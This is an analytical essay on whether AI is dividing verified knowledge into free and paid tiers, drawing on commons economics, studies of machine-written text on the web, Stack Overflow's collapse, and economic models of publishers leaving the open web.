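# How AI affects the divide between open and paid access to verified knowledge

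## What would it mean for access to knowledge to split in two?

Much verified information is free to read online, including Wikipedia, national weather forecasts, health agencies' vaccine schedules and millions of open-access scientific papers. Other verified information requires payment or proof of status, as with legal databases, much of the financial press and drug references open only to clinicians. Free and restricted sources have coexisted for as long as the web has existed, but a newer suggestion is that AI is moving the boundary between them. In this view, language models fill open pages with machine-generated text, chatbots answer the questions that used to bring people to those pages, and verified knowledge moves into collections that people must pay for, license or qualify to use.

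Verified knowledge here means material that an accountable person or body has checked, whether by editing, peer review, fact-checking or official certification. The open knowledge commons is the set of sources that anyone can read without payment or credentials. The two overlap, since an open-access paper belongs to both. Checking does not guarantee truth, because peer reviewers pass bad papers, and unchecked sources such as anonymous posts on a programming forum are often right. A split in access is a lasting gap in quality between what people and AI models get free and what they get by paying, licensing or holding a credential. Some gap has always existed. Families once bought encyclopaedias in instalments, and those who could not afford them used the library or did without. The claim to test is therefore that AI is widening the gap and that the wider gap will last.

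### Why information is hard to fence

Thomas Jefferson, in a letter of August 1813 (*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson*), compared passing on an idea to lighting one candle from another, where the second person gains light without the first losing any. Economists call such a good non-rival. Jefferson also observed that a person can keep an idea to themselves only until they share it, after which nobody can take it back. In economists' terms, excluding people from information is costly.

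These two properties together define four kinds of good. In her Nobel lecture in economics, *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom (2009) explained that Paul Samuelson separated private from public goods in 1954, James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and she and Vincent Ostrom added common-pool resources in 1977. A public good, such as a sunset, is non-rival and hard to withhold. A common-pool resource, the classic commons, is also hard to withhold but runs down with use, as a fishing ground does. A club good, such as a country club, serves many people at once, but a gatekeeper can turn away those who don't pay. A private good is rival and easy to withhold, and Hess and Ostrom (2003) give the example of a doughnut in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*.

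Text in a subscription database is as non-rival as text on an open page. A public good becomes a club good when somebody decides to keep people out and has the technology to do it. Ostrom treated the difficulty of exclusion as a matter of degree, which suits the web well, where a registration form deters some readers and determined readers get round many paywalls.

People use the word "commons" both for a type of good and for a way of owning one, and Hess and Ostrom spent much of their article distinguishing the two. Under open access, nobody has the right to exclude anyone. Under common property, a defined group holds the resource, makes rules for it and can exclude outsiders. Wikipedia has elements of both, since anyone may read it but a community with rules decides which edits survive. Its articles are non-rival, but the servers that store them and the labour that maintains their quality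 can become congested. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of collective ways to run AI, takes this point about knowledge from later work by Hess and Ostrom. A million people can read the article on penicillin at once, but an editor who spends the evening deleting invented citations cannot spend it writing. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, complained of congestion on its servers in April 2025. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) reports that the foundation traced 65 percent of its most expensive traffic to crawlers.

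### How open pages paid their way

Pages that are free to read still need funding. Governments and research funders pay for some of them. Much of the rest relied on an exchange between websites and search engines, usually without a signed agreement. A site let a search engine copy its pages into an index, and the search engine showed people a link and a line or two of text. Some of those people clicked, and their visits brought advertising income to news sites and recipe blogs, new subscribers to magazines, and donations and new volunteers to Wikipedia.

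The exchange had faults. *It's the End of the Web as We Know It*, a 2024 essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, describes an industry devoted to ranking well on Google, and blames Google's ranking system for the long personal stories that precede so many online recipes. Spammers built networks of fake links to raise poor pages in the rankings. Any damage AI has done to the open web should be measured against this flawed web rather than an idealized one.

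AI answers still draw on what websites publish but send fewer visitors back. In the essay's example, a search engine lists pages that explain how to repair a broken headlight, whereas a chatbot explains the repair itself, and the person who wrote the explanation gets no visitor. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026), a legal analysis of AI search, identifies two kinds of income at stake, subscription fees and payments for clicks on advertisements. Sites that rely on neither still need visitors. Noroozian and colleagues point out that fewer visitors probably means fewer contributors, so a volunteer encyclopaedia could lose future editors even if it loses no advertising income. The essay adds that many people write in order to reach other people. Paying publishers to supply a model would not give those writers an audience.

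### Barriers, and the uses that AI makes of text

The familiar barrier is a paywall, which lets people read a page only after they subscribe or register. A licence is a contract that sets out what someone may do with the material. An AI company may therefore want one even for pages that anyone can read free, and a university's licence may let students read a journal but forbid them to load it into a chatbot. A credential, such as a medical licence or a university affiliation, proves who the reader is, and money alone is not enough to get one. All three barriers can apply to the same journal article, as when the library pays, the student logs in and the contract limits what the student may do with the article.

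The barriers also stop different parties. A paywall may shut out a poor reader but barely hinder an AI company with a budget. A site's robots.txt file, which states which crawlers may fetch which pages, has the opposite effect. Crawlers comply with it voluntarily, and it doesn't restrict human readers. A site can therefore close to AI while staying open to the public, so the number of blocked crawlers doesn't show how many readers have lost access.

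AI companies use text for training and for retrieval. In training, a developer adjusts a model's internal parameters until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. The influence of any one page is spread across the parameters and is hard to remove. Noroozian and colleagues note that once a developer has released a model's parameters to the public, there is no effective way to make the model unlearn a source. In retrieval, the system fetches documents when someone asks a question and bases its answer on them. It can link to those documents, and the publisher can block its access to them.

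Closing a site therefore affects training and retrieval differently. A publisher that successfully blocks training crawlers in 2026 keeps its 2027 articles out of later models, but its 2019 articles may already have shaped existing ones. Blocking retrieval takes effect immediately and matters most for news, prices and anything else that changed after the model's training ended.

### Enclosure, from pasture to papers

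Writers who fear a split often compare it to the enclosure of land in England. In preindustrial England, villagers had rights to use land they did not own. Under local rules, they could graze animals on the fields after harvest, gather firewood or cut turf. Enclosure abolished these rights and turned the land into separate private holdings. Until the eighteenth century, enclosing a whole parish required every landowner's consent. Acts of Parliament then allowed it if the owners of roughly three-quarters of the land, by value, agreed. According to UK Parliament figures, over 5,200 enclosure bills between 1604 and 1914 affected 6.8 million acres, just over a fifth of England.

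The benefits of enclosure are still in dispute. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2022), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, assembled data on some 15,000 parishes. Parishes with the most to gain were the most likely to petition, so simply comparing enclosed and unenclosed parishes would be misleading. The economists used the success rate of petitions from comparable neighbours as a source of near-random variation in enclosure. Where the parliamentary route determined whether a parish enclosed, enclosure raised crop yields by 45 percent. Their estimate across parishes in general is 75 to 78 percent smaller, or a gain of about 10 percent, which is close to the 2.5 to 13 percent that earlier economic historians had found. Enclosure also substantially increased land inequality, leaving fewer people with a claim on the land.

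In *Fencing off ideas*, James Boyle (2002), a law professor at Duke, applied the comparison to intellectual property. He argued that a "second enclosure movement" was under way, in which legislatures and courts extended private rights to databases, business methods and gene sequences. In 1918 the American jurist Louis Brandeis could still call knowledge, once its holder had communicated it, "free as the air to common use". Boyle thought the economic case for enclosing knowledge was much weaker than the case for enclosing land. Overuse does not ruin a text as it does a pasture, so preventing overuse cannot justify enclosing knowledge. And because people make new information out of old information, each new restriction raises someone else's costs.

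The remaining question is who will produce the work if nobody has to pay for it. Boyle pointed to open-source software, which volunteers were writing to a high standard. That is a good answer where people will work unpaid, but it is less reassuring about court reporting, which fewer people may be willing to do without pay.

In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (October 2026), P. K. G. Williams of the Center for Astrophysics argues that AI makes it feasible to enclose the scientific literature. Williams describes science as a form of peer production, in which many people choose their own tasks and add the results to a shared literature, with peer review to keep bad contributions out. Commercial publishers have long tried to own this system, but Williams argues that they reached a stalemate because researchers control the supply of papers. AI breaks the stalemate in two ways.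 It lets companies turn the whole literature into a private product at a scale nobody could manage before, and it floods reviewers and editors with poor submissions that wear them down. Williams sees enclosure as a political choice, though the economic incentives favour it.

Williams acknowledges that the size of the economic gains from English enclosure is debated, that the commoners' lives beforehand were "difficult and desperately poor", and that some communities agreed to enclosure and did well out of it. Williams still sides with the historian E. P. Thompson, who called enclosure robbery.

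A different concession seems more damaging to the analogy. Williams accepts that, in a narrow sense, AI companies leave the existing commons intact. Hedges kept villagers from grazing their cows on enclosed land, but a paper remains readable after a model has trained on it. Access would split only if the publishers who produce or host the checked material responded to the AI companies by closing it.

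### The claim and its rivals

Set out in order, the claim has four links:

1. Decline: open sources lose quality.
2. Withdrawal: producers of checked material take it off the open web or charge for it.
3. Payment: readers, institutions and AI companies buy it.
4. Exclusion: people and models that cannot pay are left with worse.

Evidence of decline has to measure quality, such as error rates or the soundness of citations, in the same way before and after AI writing became common. The amount of machine-written text is not enough, because both models and people can write accurate or inaccurate pages. Steady or improving scores would count against this link, and they are plausible. Noroozian and colleagues worry a good deal about the commons, but they also expect AI to improve catalogues and translate collections for wider audiences. Williams grants that AI has added cutting-edge mathematical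 results to the shared literature.

The withdrawal of checked material from free access would look doubtful if the free share held steady or grew, for instance because research funders insisted on open access. The average quality of what stays open also need not fall if weak sites close as often as strong ones.

Access splits in two only if some customers pay for the knowledge behind paywalls. If nobody pays, everybody loses and there is no split. Stagnant subscriptions, cancelled library contracts or AI companies obtaining the same material without paying would all be evidence against this condition. The condition may also hold for some producers and not for others. *Great Disappearance Acts* reports that large publishing houses can negotiate payment, while small ones struggle to earn anything from their content or to protect it. A small specialist publisher might then stop publishing.

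Whether free readers are worse off depends on the comparison, because they could fall further behind paying readers and still be better informed than they were in 2021. In its serious form, the claim that access is splitting in two requires a lasting gap between the two groups, and the case for alarm is stronger if free readers also become less informed than they were. Tests in which free sources handled ordinary questions about as well as paid ones would count against the claim, as would free chatbots that pass on what their makers have licensed. Facts can also spread beyond paywalls, because copyright covers a newspaper's wording but lets other outlets report the same facts. Boyle stressed that Anglo-American law has traditionally kept facts free.

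If producers are closing their pages, the declining quality of the rest of the open web may not be the cause. Another possible cause is lost income, because AI answers take away visitors and the revenue they bring. A newspaper losing income this way would put up a paywall however good the rest of the open web was. If lost income is the cause, closures should follow drops in traffic and cluster among sites that depend on advertising, and new income should reopen some pages. If declining quality is the cause, closures should cluster where readers can no longer tell careful work from filler, so that careful work no longer pays for itself.

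The other rival explanation is an older trend, since paywalls were spreading long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2003, Hess and Ostrom wrote that once-free information was "increasingly being privatized, monitored, encrypted, and restricted", and they listed publishers' licensing and bundling among the pressures on libraries. The New York Times began charging frequent online readers in 2011. AI may account for any acceleration in closure since 2022, but for little of the closure that continues at the older pace.

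## Are open sources getting worse?

Open sources could get worse if their pages contain more errors, resemble one another more, or become harder to find. A thousand accurate rewrites of a health agency's vaccine leaflet would add no errors to the web, but they could make the original harder for a parent to find. A source can also decline because people stop adding to it, even if its existing pages stay as good as they were. Most of the research starts with the amount of machine text (text that a language model wrote or substantially revised), which is easier to measure.

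### How much of the web is machine text?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the largest count, estimates that about 24 percent of web pages contained machine text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The study sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web made between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive. It left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, because detectors are unreliable on short passages.

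The growth is uneven. The researchers sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. Machine text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the Financial Times, and on 27.5 percent of pages in the lowest. The two lowest tiers hold 99 percent of all sites, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, and account for almost four-fifths of the total increase. Machine text appeared on 29.5 percent of .com pages and 14.6 percent of .org pages, but on only about 6 percent of American university (.edu) and government (.gov) pages.

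This pattern weakens the case for alarm. Hardly anyone relies on a small business's website for verified knowledge, and the institutions that publish much of the free verified material use the least machine text. Their share was below 3 percent in early 2024, though it has more than doubled since. The count also includes pages that a person wrote and a model only edited. If a county clerk uses a chatbot to tidy up a recycling schedule, that page adds to the total even though its readers are no worse informed.

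### Why a raw detector count misleads

A detector flags some human pages by mistake and misses some machine pages, and the two errors rarely cancel out. Suppose *p* is the true share of machine text, *s* the share of machine pages that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. Then:

flagged share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Rearranging gives the true share:

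*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Visokay and colleagues estimated *f* from the 30 snapshots made before January 2022, when people published so little machine text that nearly every flag had to be a false alarm. Their main detector, an open model from the company Pangram, flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages and 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language. A raw count of flags would therefore have greatly overstated the amount of machine text. As a check, the researchers ran Pangram's newer commercial detector on 20,100 of these early pages. It flagged two, while the open model had flagged 1,593.

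Missed pages make the raw count too low. On one standard test, the open model caught 72 percent of fully machine-written texts in English but only 36 percent in other languages. With a catch rate of 72 percent and false alarms at 4.5 percent, a raw count of 21 percent implies a true share of about 24 percent. The researchers used a more elaborate version of this correction, a Bayesian hierarchical model that estimates the true share and both error rates together for each combination of language, page length, site type and link tier. Where a group has little data, the model also uses data from similar groups. The 95 percent credible interval for August 2026 is 22.9 to 24.4 percent, which means that if the model is right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true share is in that range.

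That interval looks too narrow to me once one considers what the model has to assume.

Nobody has a labelled sample of the machine text on the web, so the detectors' catch rates were measured on test collections, which for languages other than English contain the output of 2023-era models. If the detectors now catch fewer pages than they did in those tests, the true share of machine text is higher than estimated. The second detector, which ran on English pages as an independent check, performed at about chance on real web pages in the fitted model, so the estimate depends mostly on Pangram.

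The sample also omits pages behind logins and on sites that block Common Crawl's crawler. If careful publishers have been blocking it, the machine-written share of the remaining pages would rise even if the amount of machine-written text online stayed the same. People can still read many of the blocked sites, so the crawlable web may look worse than the web people see.

### New pages and old pages

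Other studies report shares ranging from 10 to 50 percent, largely because they count different things. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only newly published websites. It uses monthly samples of English pages from the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025, with the first archived copy of each page and no more than one page per site. By mid-2025, about 35 percent of the new sites contained AI-generated text.

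The figures of 35 percent for new sites and 24 percent for all pages are compatible, because people wrote many of the web's pages before ChatGPT existed. The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference within a single dataset, with signs of machine text on 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026 but on 35 percent of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. However, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, according to Pew's account of its methods, and dated pages may not be typical.

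The marketing firm Graphite restricted its count further, to new English-language articles. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), it reported that about half of these were written mainly by AI models, and that this share had stayed flat for five quarters. The share among all online articles will still rise as long as half of new articles are machine-written and less than half of older ones are.

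It is harder to explain why Pew found 10 percent when Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8 percent for English-only pages a month later. The two figures measure much the same thing, and both teams used Common Crawl and Pangram's open model. Pew didn't correct for detector errors, but doing so closes little of the gap. If the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written pages, which is about what Pew saw before ChatGPT, and catches 72 percent of machine-written ones, the corrected figure is 13 percent. The teams also extracted page text differently and set different cut-offs for flagging a page, and Pew's cut-off may miss much more machine text. Until somebody runs both methods on the same pages, the evidence supports only a broad range of a tenth to a third of English pages.

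### Do open pages contain more errors?

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether errors rose with machine text. A language model extracted up to five factual claims from each page in the monthly samples, and paid fact-checkers searched for evidence on each claim. Months with more machine text tended to have a slightly smaller share of refuted claims, but the correlation was not statistically significant (−0.19, p = 0.27).

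Most Americans expect the opposite. About 75 percent of the people surveyed for the same study agreed that they were meeting more false information as AI content spread. (The published shares for agreement, neutrality and disagreement add up to 110 percent, so at least one of them is wrong.)

The accuracy test could have detected a large rise in errors, but not a modest one. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 in either direction to be significant. Fifty fact-checkers with five articles each could cover fewer than eight articles per monthly sample, or at most about 38 claims. If 5 percent of claims on human pages and 10 percent on machine pages were false, the overall error rate would rise from 5 to 6.75 percent as machine text grew from nothing to 35 percent of new sites. Chance alone would typically move a monthly figure based on 38 claims by about 3.5 points,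 twice the size of that rise. The test would therefore usually miss the rise, even with machine pages twice as error-prone as human ones.

It would also miss some errors, because only claims that reliable evidence contradicted counted as false. If a model invents a quotation from a local shopkeeper, a fact-checker will probably find no evidence either way and mark the claim as unverifiable.

Errors found in American newspapers include invented quotations. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a Pangram detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1 percent as partly or wholly machine-written. The researchers then checked 100 articles labelled fully machine-written and 100 labelled human, and found at least one invented claim in 41 of the first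 group and 5 of the second.

This is the strongest evidence here that machine text brings errors, and it comes from edited publications, which readers have reason to treat as verified. Some of the difference may be due to understaffed newsrooms. The detector flagged 9.3 percent of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, against 1.7 percent at larger ones, and a paper without enough staff to write its own articles may also lack the staff to check them. The audit sorted papers by circulation, not price, so it doesn't show whether paying readers get fewer invented quotations.

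The two findings can be reconciled because fully machine-written articles made up only about 5 percent of the newspaper sample. If 41 percent of those contain invented information, compared with 5 percent of the rest, the share of all articles with invented information rises from 5 to roughly 7 percent. That is a small change in the average article, even though readers of machine-written ones are much worse off.

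All four of these teams relied on Pangram's detectors, and Pangram employees co-wrote the newspaper audit. Russell and colleagues compared Pangram's labels with those of a rival detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles, and the two agreed on 88 percent. Even so, a systematic fault in Pangram's detectors would affect most of what researchers currently know about the spread of machine text.

### Do they say the same things?

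There is stronger evidence that pages become more alike as machine text increases. Dolezal and colleagues converted each page into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how closely pairs of pages matched, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Months with more machine text had more similar pages (a correlation of 0.47, p = 0.004), and this result would remain statistically significant after a strict adjustment for testing six hypotheses. Similarity scores were also 33 percent higher among machine pages than among human pages.

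That percentage describes a small difference between two small numbers, 0.070 and 0.053, since two random web pages usually have little in common. The difference may also reflect subject matter. If people use models mostly to write marketing copy, machine-written pages will resemble one another for that reason, even if the range of ideas elsewhere on the web hasn't shrunk. That would fit the finding that machine-written pages were about twice as positive in tone. The researchers found no significant rise in uniformity of style, although 83 percent of the people surveyed believed style had become more uniform, and no significant fall in the number of links to outside sources.

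Web pages that repeat the same information can mislead readers even if each page is mostly accurate. Someone who finds the same dosage on five websites may think five independent sources confirm it, when five AI models have paraphrased the same original.

### Is a good page harder to find?

Evidence on how hard it is to find a good page is mostly indirect, and some of it is reassuring. Links steer readers towards a small share of pages. Across all the snapshots of Visokay and colleagues, the most linked-to tier held about 4 percent of pages, but a person following links at random would spend about 30 percent of their time there. Search engines may also filter out much of the rest. Graphite suspects that the share of new articles written by machines has levelled off because publishers found that such articles do badly in search results. If that is right, most machine-written pages get few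 visitors. This is only a hypothesis, however, from a firm whose clients care about search rankings.

Readers probably now find it harder to judge a page once they have opened it. Russell and colleagues found that only seven of the 200 newspaper articles the detector flagged disclosed the use of AI. Fluent prose used to be a rough sign that somebody had taken trouble over a page, but anyone can now generate it with little effort. A reader who can't tell a reported article from a generated one has to check both or distrust both. Dolezal and colleagues raise the possibility that people will start to discount everything they read online, including what is true.

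### Machine text in papers and encyclopaedias

Scholarly papers and Wikipedia have gatekeepers, but a good deal of machine text gets past them. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much from changes in word frequencies across more than a million papers and preprints. They found that by September 2024, models had modified up to 22 percent of the text in computer science papers, and up to 9 percent in mathematics papers and the Nature family of journals. These estimates are more than two years old and probably far too low for 2026. They are also a poor measure of quality, because a chemist who writes in a second language and has a model correct the grammar may produce a clearer paper with the same results.

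The use of AI models to check research is more worrying for verified knowledge. *The AI review lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-assisted peer reviews were widespread at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and that they raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance. If a model gives more lenient reviews than the reviewer would, passing peer review is weaker evidence that a paper is sound. This would affect open and paid sources alike, so it wouldn't widen the gap between them.

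*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) used AI detectors set to flag 1 percent of articles written before capable models existed. With the same settings, the detectors flagged over 5 percent of English articles created in August 2024. The flagged articles tended to be of lower quality, and many promoted a business or a point of view. New articles are a tiny share of Wikipedia's millions, so this is better evidence of extra work for editors than of a decline in Wikipedia's overall quality.

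It is less clear whether AI is also reducing the number of people willing to do that work. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that ChatGPT could largely reproduce with articles that it couldn't. Among newly created, popular articles, editing and reading both fell more for those ChatGPT could largely reproduce. This partly supports the worry that an encyclopaedia that loses readers to AI answers will also lose editors, but the finding covers only one part of Wikipedia and an early version of ChatGPT.

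### The collapse of Stack Overflow

The clearest fall in contributions is at Stack Overflow, a free site where programmers answer one another's questions. No accountable editor verifies the answers, but readers vote on them and point out mistakes. According to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German technology site, users asked 969 questions in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and 207,169 in March 2014, the site's busiest month. Counts for recent months differ by hundreds of questions depending on when someone queries the site's database, but the fall is still about 99 percent.

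Monthly questions had nearly halved before ChatGPT appeared, so AI didn't start the decline. Many programmers blame moderators who closed beginners' questions as duplicates. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* adds that the later fall can't all be attributed to AI, because moderators went on strike in 2023 and the site changed its rules on AI content.

But the older trend explains only a small part of the decline. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gives yearly totals of 1.86 million questions in 2020 and 1.34 million in 2022, a fall of about 15 percent a year. At that rate, the site would still have received roughly 58,000 questions in September 2026. The strike ended in August 2023, and most of the remaining questions disappeared after that. Meanwhile, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025, according to Stack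 Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), a review of the company's own surveys.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) tried to isolate the effect of AI by comparing Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early ChatGPT was little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 percent relative to these sites. Readers' votes on new posts showed no significant change in quality.

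The site at first lost routine questions, but it has since lost novel ones too. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study in which Sharma and Li analysed 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent, or about 1,672 a month. Having fewer duplicates and more novel problems might have improved the site. But in September 2026, the site received fewer questions in total than that monthly increase.

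In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community rejects claims that the site is dead, arguing that its knowledge is still there and that people now reach it by other routes. Some 24 million questions and 36 million answers do remain free to read, and none became less accurate because programmers began asking chatbots instead. But software changes, and an answer from 2019 may not work with this year's version. Programmers used to add a comment saying so. When a chatbot solves the same problem, the solution stays in one person's chat history, where nobody else can find or correct it.

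Studies conflict on who has stopped contributing. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users in the first six months. A later study by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months. Ching found that the users with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

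## Why might the best sources be the first to leave the open web?

If Stack Overflow's most respected contributors leave faster than the rest, new answers could get worse on average even if everyone who stays is as careful as before. Economists call it adverse selection when the better members of a pool leave first and the average quality of the rest falls. This could happen to the open web in two ways. On the pollution route, unreliable pages make free searching so laborious that readers begin to pay for checked material, and careful publishers start charging for their work. On the lost-income route, AI answers take away the visits that paid for free pages, and careful publishers gain the most from selling their work another way.

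### The cost of searching among bad pages

Suppose that a share *s* of the pages a reader meets is unreliable, and that checking a page costs *c*, in money or in time. A reader who checks pages one by one until one passes will need 1/(1 − *s*) checks on average, so:

expected cost of a reliable page = *c* / (1 − *s*)

The reader checks 1.25 pages on average when *s* is 0.2 and 4 when it is 0.75. These values of *s* are illustrations, not estimates for the real web. The number of checks rises faster as *s* increases. Raising *s* from 0.2 to 0.5 adds less than one check, while raising it from 0.75 to 0.9 adds six.

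A reader does better with a checked collection once its price per answer is below *c*/(1 − *s*). If a subscription costs $20 a month and checking a page costs $1 of the reader's time, the subscription is worth buying for anyone with more than 16 questions a month when *s* is 0.2, or more than five when *s* is 0.75. The first to pay will therefore be people who look things up all day and people whose time is expensive, such as lawyers and hospital pharmacists. Someone who looks up a drug interaction twice a year will keep using free pages and will probably stop checking them.

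The formula depends on the share of bad pages among those a reader meets after a search engine has ranked them. The 24 percent of pages with machine text doesn't measure that share, and Dolezal and colleagues found no significant rise in false claims as machine text spread. The effort of checking may have changed more than *s* has. It rises when fluent prose is no longer a sign of care, and falls if a reader can hand the checking to a competent AI model. The formula also assumes that each page is independent of the others, which is false when sites copy the same faulty original.

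### When readers cannot see quality

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) gives the classic account of how bad goods drive out good ones. Owners of used cars know how good their cars are, but buyers know only the average. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars of quality 1 or less will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1. If the price falls, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average quality falls too. At any price *p* up to 2, the average car on offer is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer, so nobody trades.

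Free web pages earn advertising money from readers' attention. If readers can't tell careful pages from careless ones before they click, both kinds attract the same visits and revenue, though the careful page cost more to make. Its author pays for all the extra work, while most of the benefit goes to the reputation of web pages in general.

Akerlof names guarantees and brand names among the market's remedies for the lemons problem. A newspaper's masthead and a journal's title are brand names. The problem therefore hurts good but unknown authors most, such as a retired engineer with a meticulous site about boilers. Readers can still recognise the quality of a well-known newspaper if it stays open.

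Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, give another reason why the share of bad pages might grow. They assume that AI replaces human labour in producing low-quality content, while high-quality content still needs skilled people working alongside AI. Cheaper AI then lowers the cost of low-quality content more than that of high-quality content. Under their simulation's settings, a 1 percent fall in the price of AI lowers the unit cost of low-quality content by about 0.88 percent and that of high-quality content by about 0.27 percent.

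The result is what they call a "polluted information equilibrium", in which nobody gains by changing course alone, even though everyone could do better by changing together. Producers of junk ignore the harm it does. The platform earns advertising money from junk as well as good work, so it moderates too little. A reader who exposes a fake gets only a small part of the benefit, so readers check too little.

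Zhang and Zhang conclude that progress in AI can leave society worse off. In their simulation, low-quality content took 95 percent of the available attention when the price of AI was 0.6, and 57 percent when it was 1.4. But the correlation between the price of AI and social welfare was only 0.17, which only weakly supports their conclusion. They also claim a unique equilibrium in the abstract but prove only that at least one exists, so an outcome with less low-quality content might be possible with the same technology. Their assumption about skilled labour is also becoming less plausible, given the mathematical results that even Williams credits to AI.

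Producers in this model earn money only from advertising. The model can explain a rise in *s*, but it doesn't include paywalls, so it can't explain why careful producers would move behind them.

### An experiment with newspaper readers

The pollution route also depends on readers responding to unreliable material by turning to trusted sources, when they might just as well distrust everything. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with the German daily Süddeutsche Zeitung. About 17,200 people took a short picture quiz in February and March 2025. The group asked to spot AI-generated images got 28 percent of the answers right, while the group asked to identify the countries where photographs were taken got 88 percent right.

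The AI quiz reduced trust in the news, including in the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Yet over the next three days, the people who took it visited the newspaper's site 2.5 percent more than the comparison group, and over five months about a third fewer of them dropped their subscriptions. The researchers' explanation is that fakes make every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper can filter some of them out, so its advantage over other sources grows even as readers trust it less.

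This is good evidence that worry about fakes helps a trusted newspaper keep its customers, but much weaker evidence that it attracts new ones, since 94 percent of the participants already subscribed and the quiz did not change what people said they would pay. Most of the extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers hardly responded, which fits the arithmetic of the subscription example. The worry may also fade, as a follow-up survey with a different sample in February 2026 found no remaining difference in concern about misinformation.

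### How lost visits could push out the best publishers

The lost-income route doesn't require free pages to get worse first. Its clearest statement is a model by Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, which concerns answer engines, meaning search engines that write their own answers from the pages they crawl. Each publisher has a quality *q* between 0 and 1 and decides whether to let the engine's crawler in:

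income if open = *r*(1 − *e*)*q*

income if closed = *wq* − *k*

Here *r* is what search visits would earn per unit of quality if the engine sent every reader to the site, and *e* is the share of a page's value that the engine keeps by answering the question itself. A closed publisher earns *w* per unit of quality from subscriptions, licences or a direct audience, and pays a fixed cost *k* for closing. Peyronnet assumes that *k* is smaller than *w* and *w* is smaller than *r*, so search visits earn more than the closed alternatives if the engine sends every reader to the site.

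Closing pays when *wq* − *k* exceeds *r*(1 − *e*)*q*, or, after collecting the terms in *q*, when *q* × (*w* − *r*(1 − *e*)) exceeds *k*. While the bracket is zero or negative, nobody gains by closing. Once it is positive, every publisher above a certain quality closes:

cutoff = *k* / (*w* − *r*(1 − *e*))

If the formula gives a cutoff above 1, every publisher falls below it and stays open. The best publishers close first because higher quality increases the gain from closing but not the cost.

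For a worked case, let *r* be 1, *w* 0.6 and *k* 0.1, and spread quality evenly from 0 to 1.

| Share the engine keeps (*e*) | Quality cutoff | Publishers that close | Average quality of open sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 1 | none | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.125 |
| 1.0 | 0.17 | 83% | 0.08 |

When the engine keeps 80 percent, a publisher of quality 0.9 earns 0.18 by staying open and 0.44 by closing. A publisher of quality 0.2 earns 0.04 by staying open and 0.02 by closing, so it stays open.

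Subscriptions start to earn more than search visits per unit of quality when *e* reaches 0.4, but the difference doesn't cover the cost of closing access until *e* reaches 0.5. Peyronnet calls this interval the dead zone. A few years in which AI answers spread and no source leaves the open web would therefore be consistent with the model.

In Akerlof's market, good cars stay in the garage because buyers can't recognise them. In Peyronnet's model, good publishers leave because buyers can.

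### The erosion threshold

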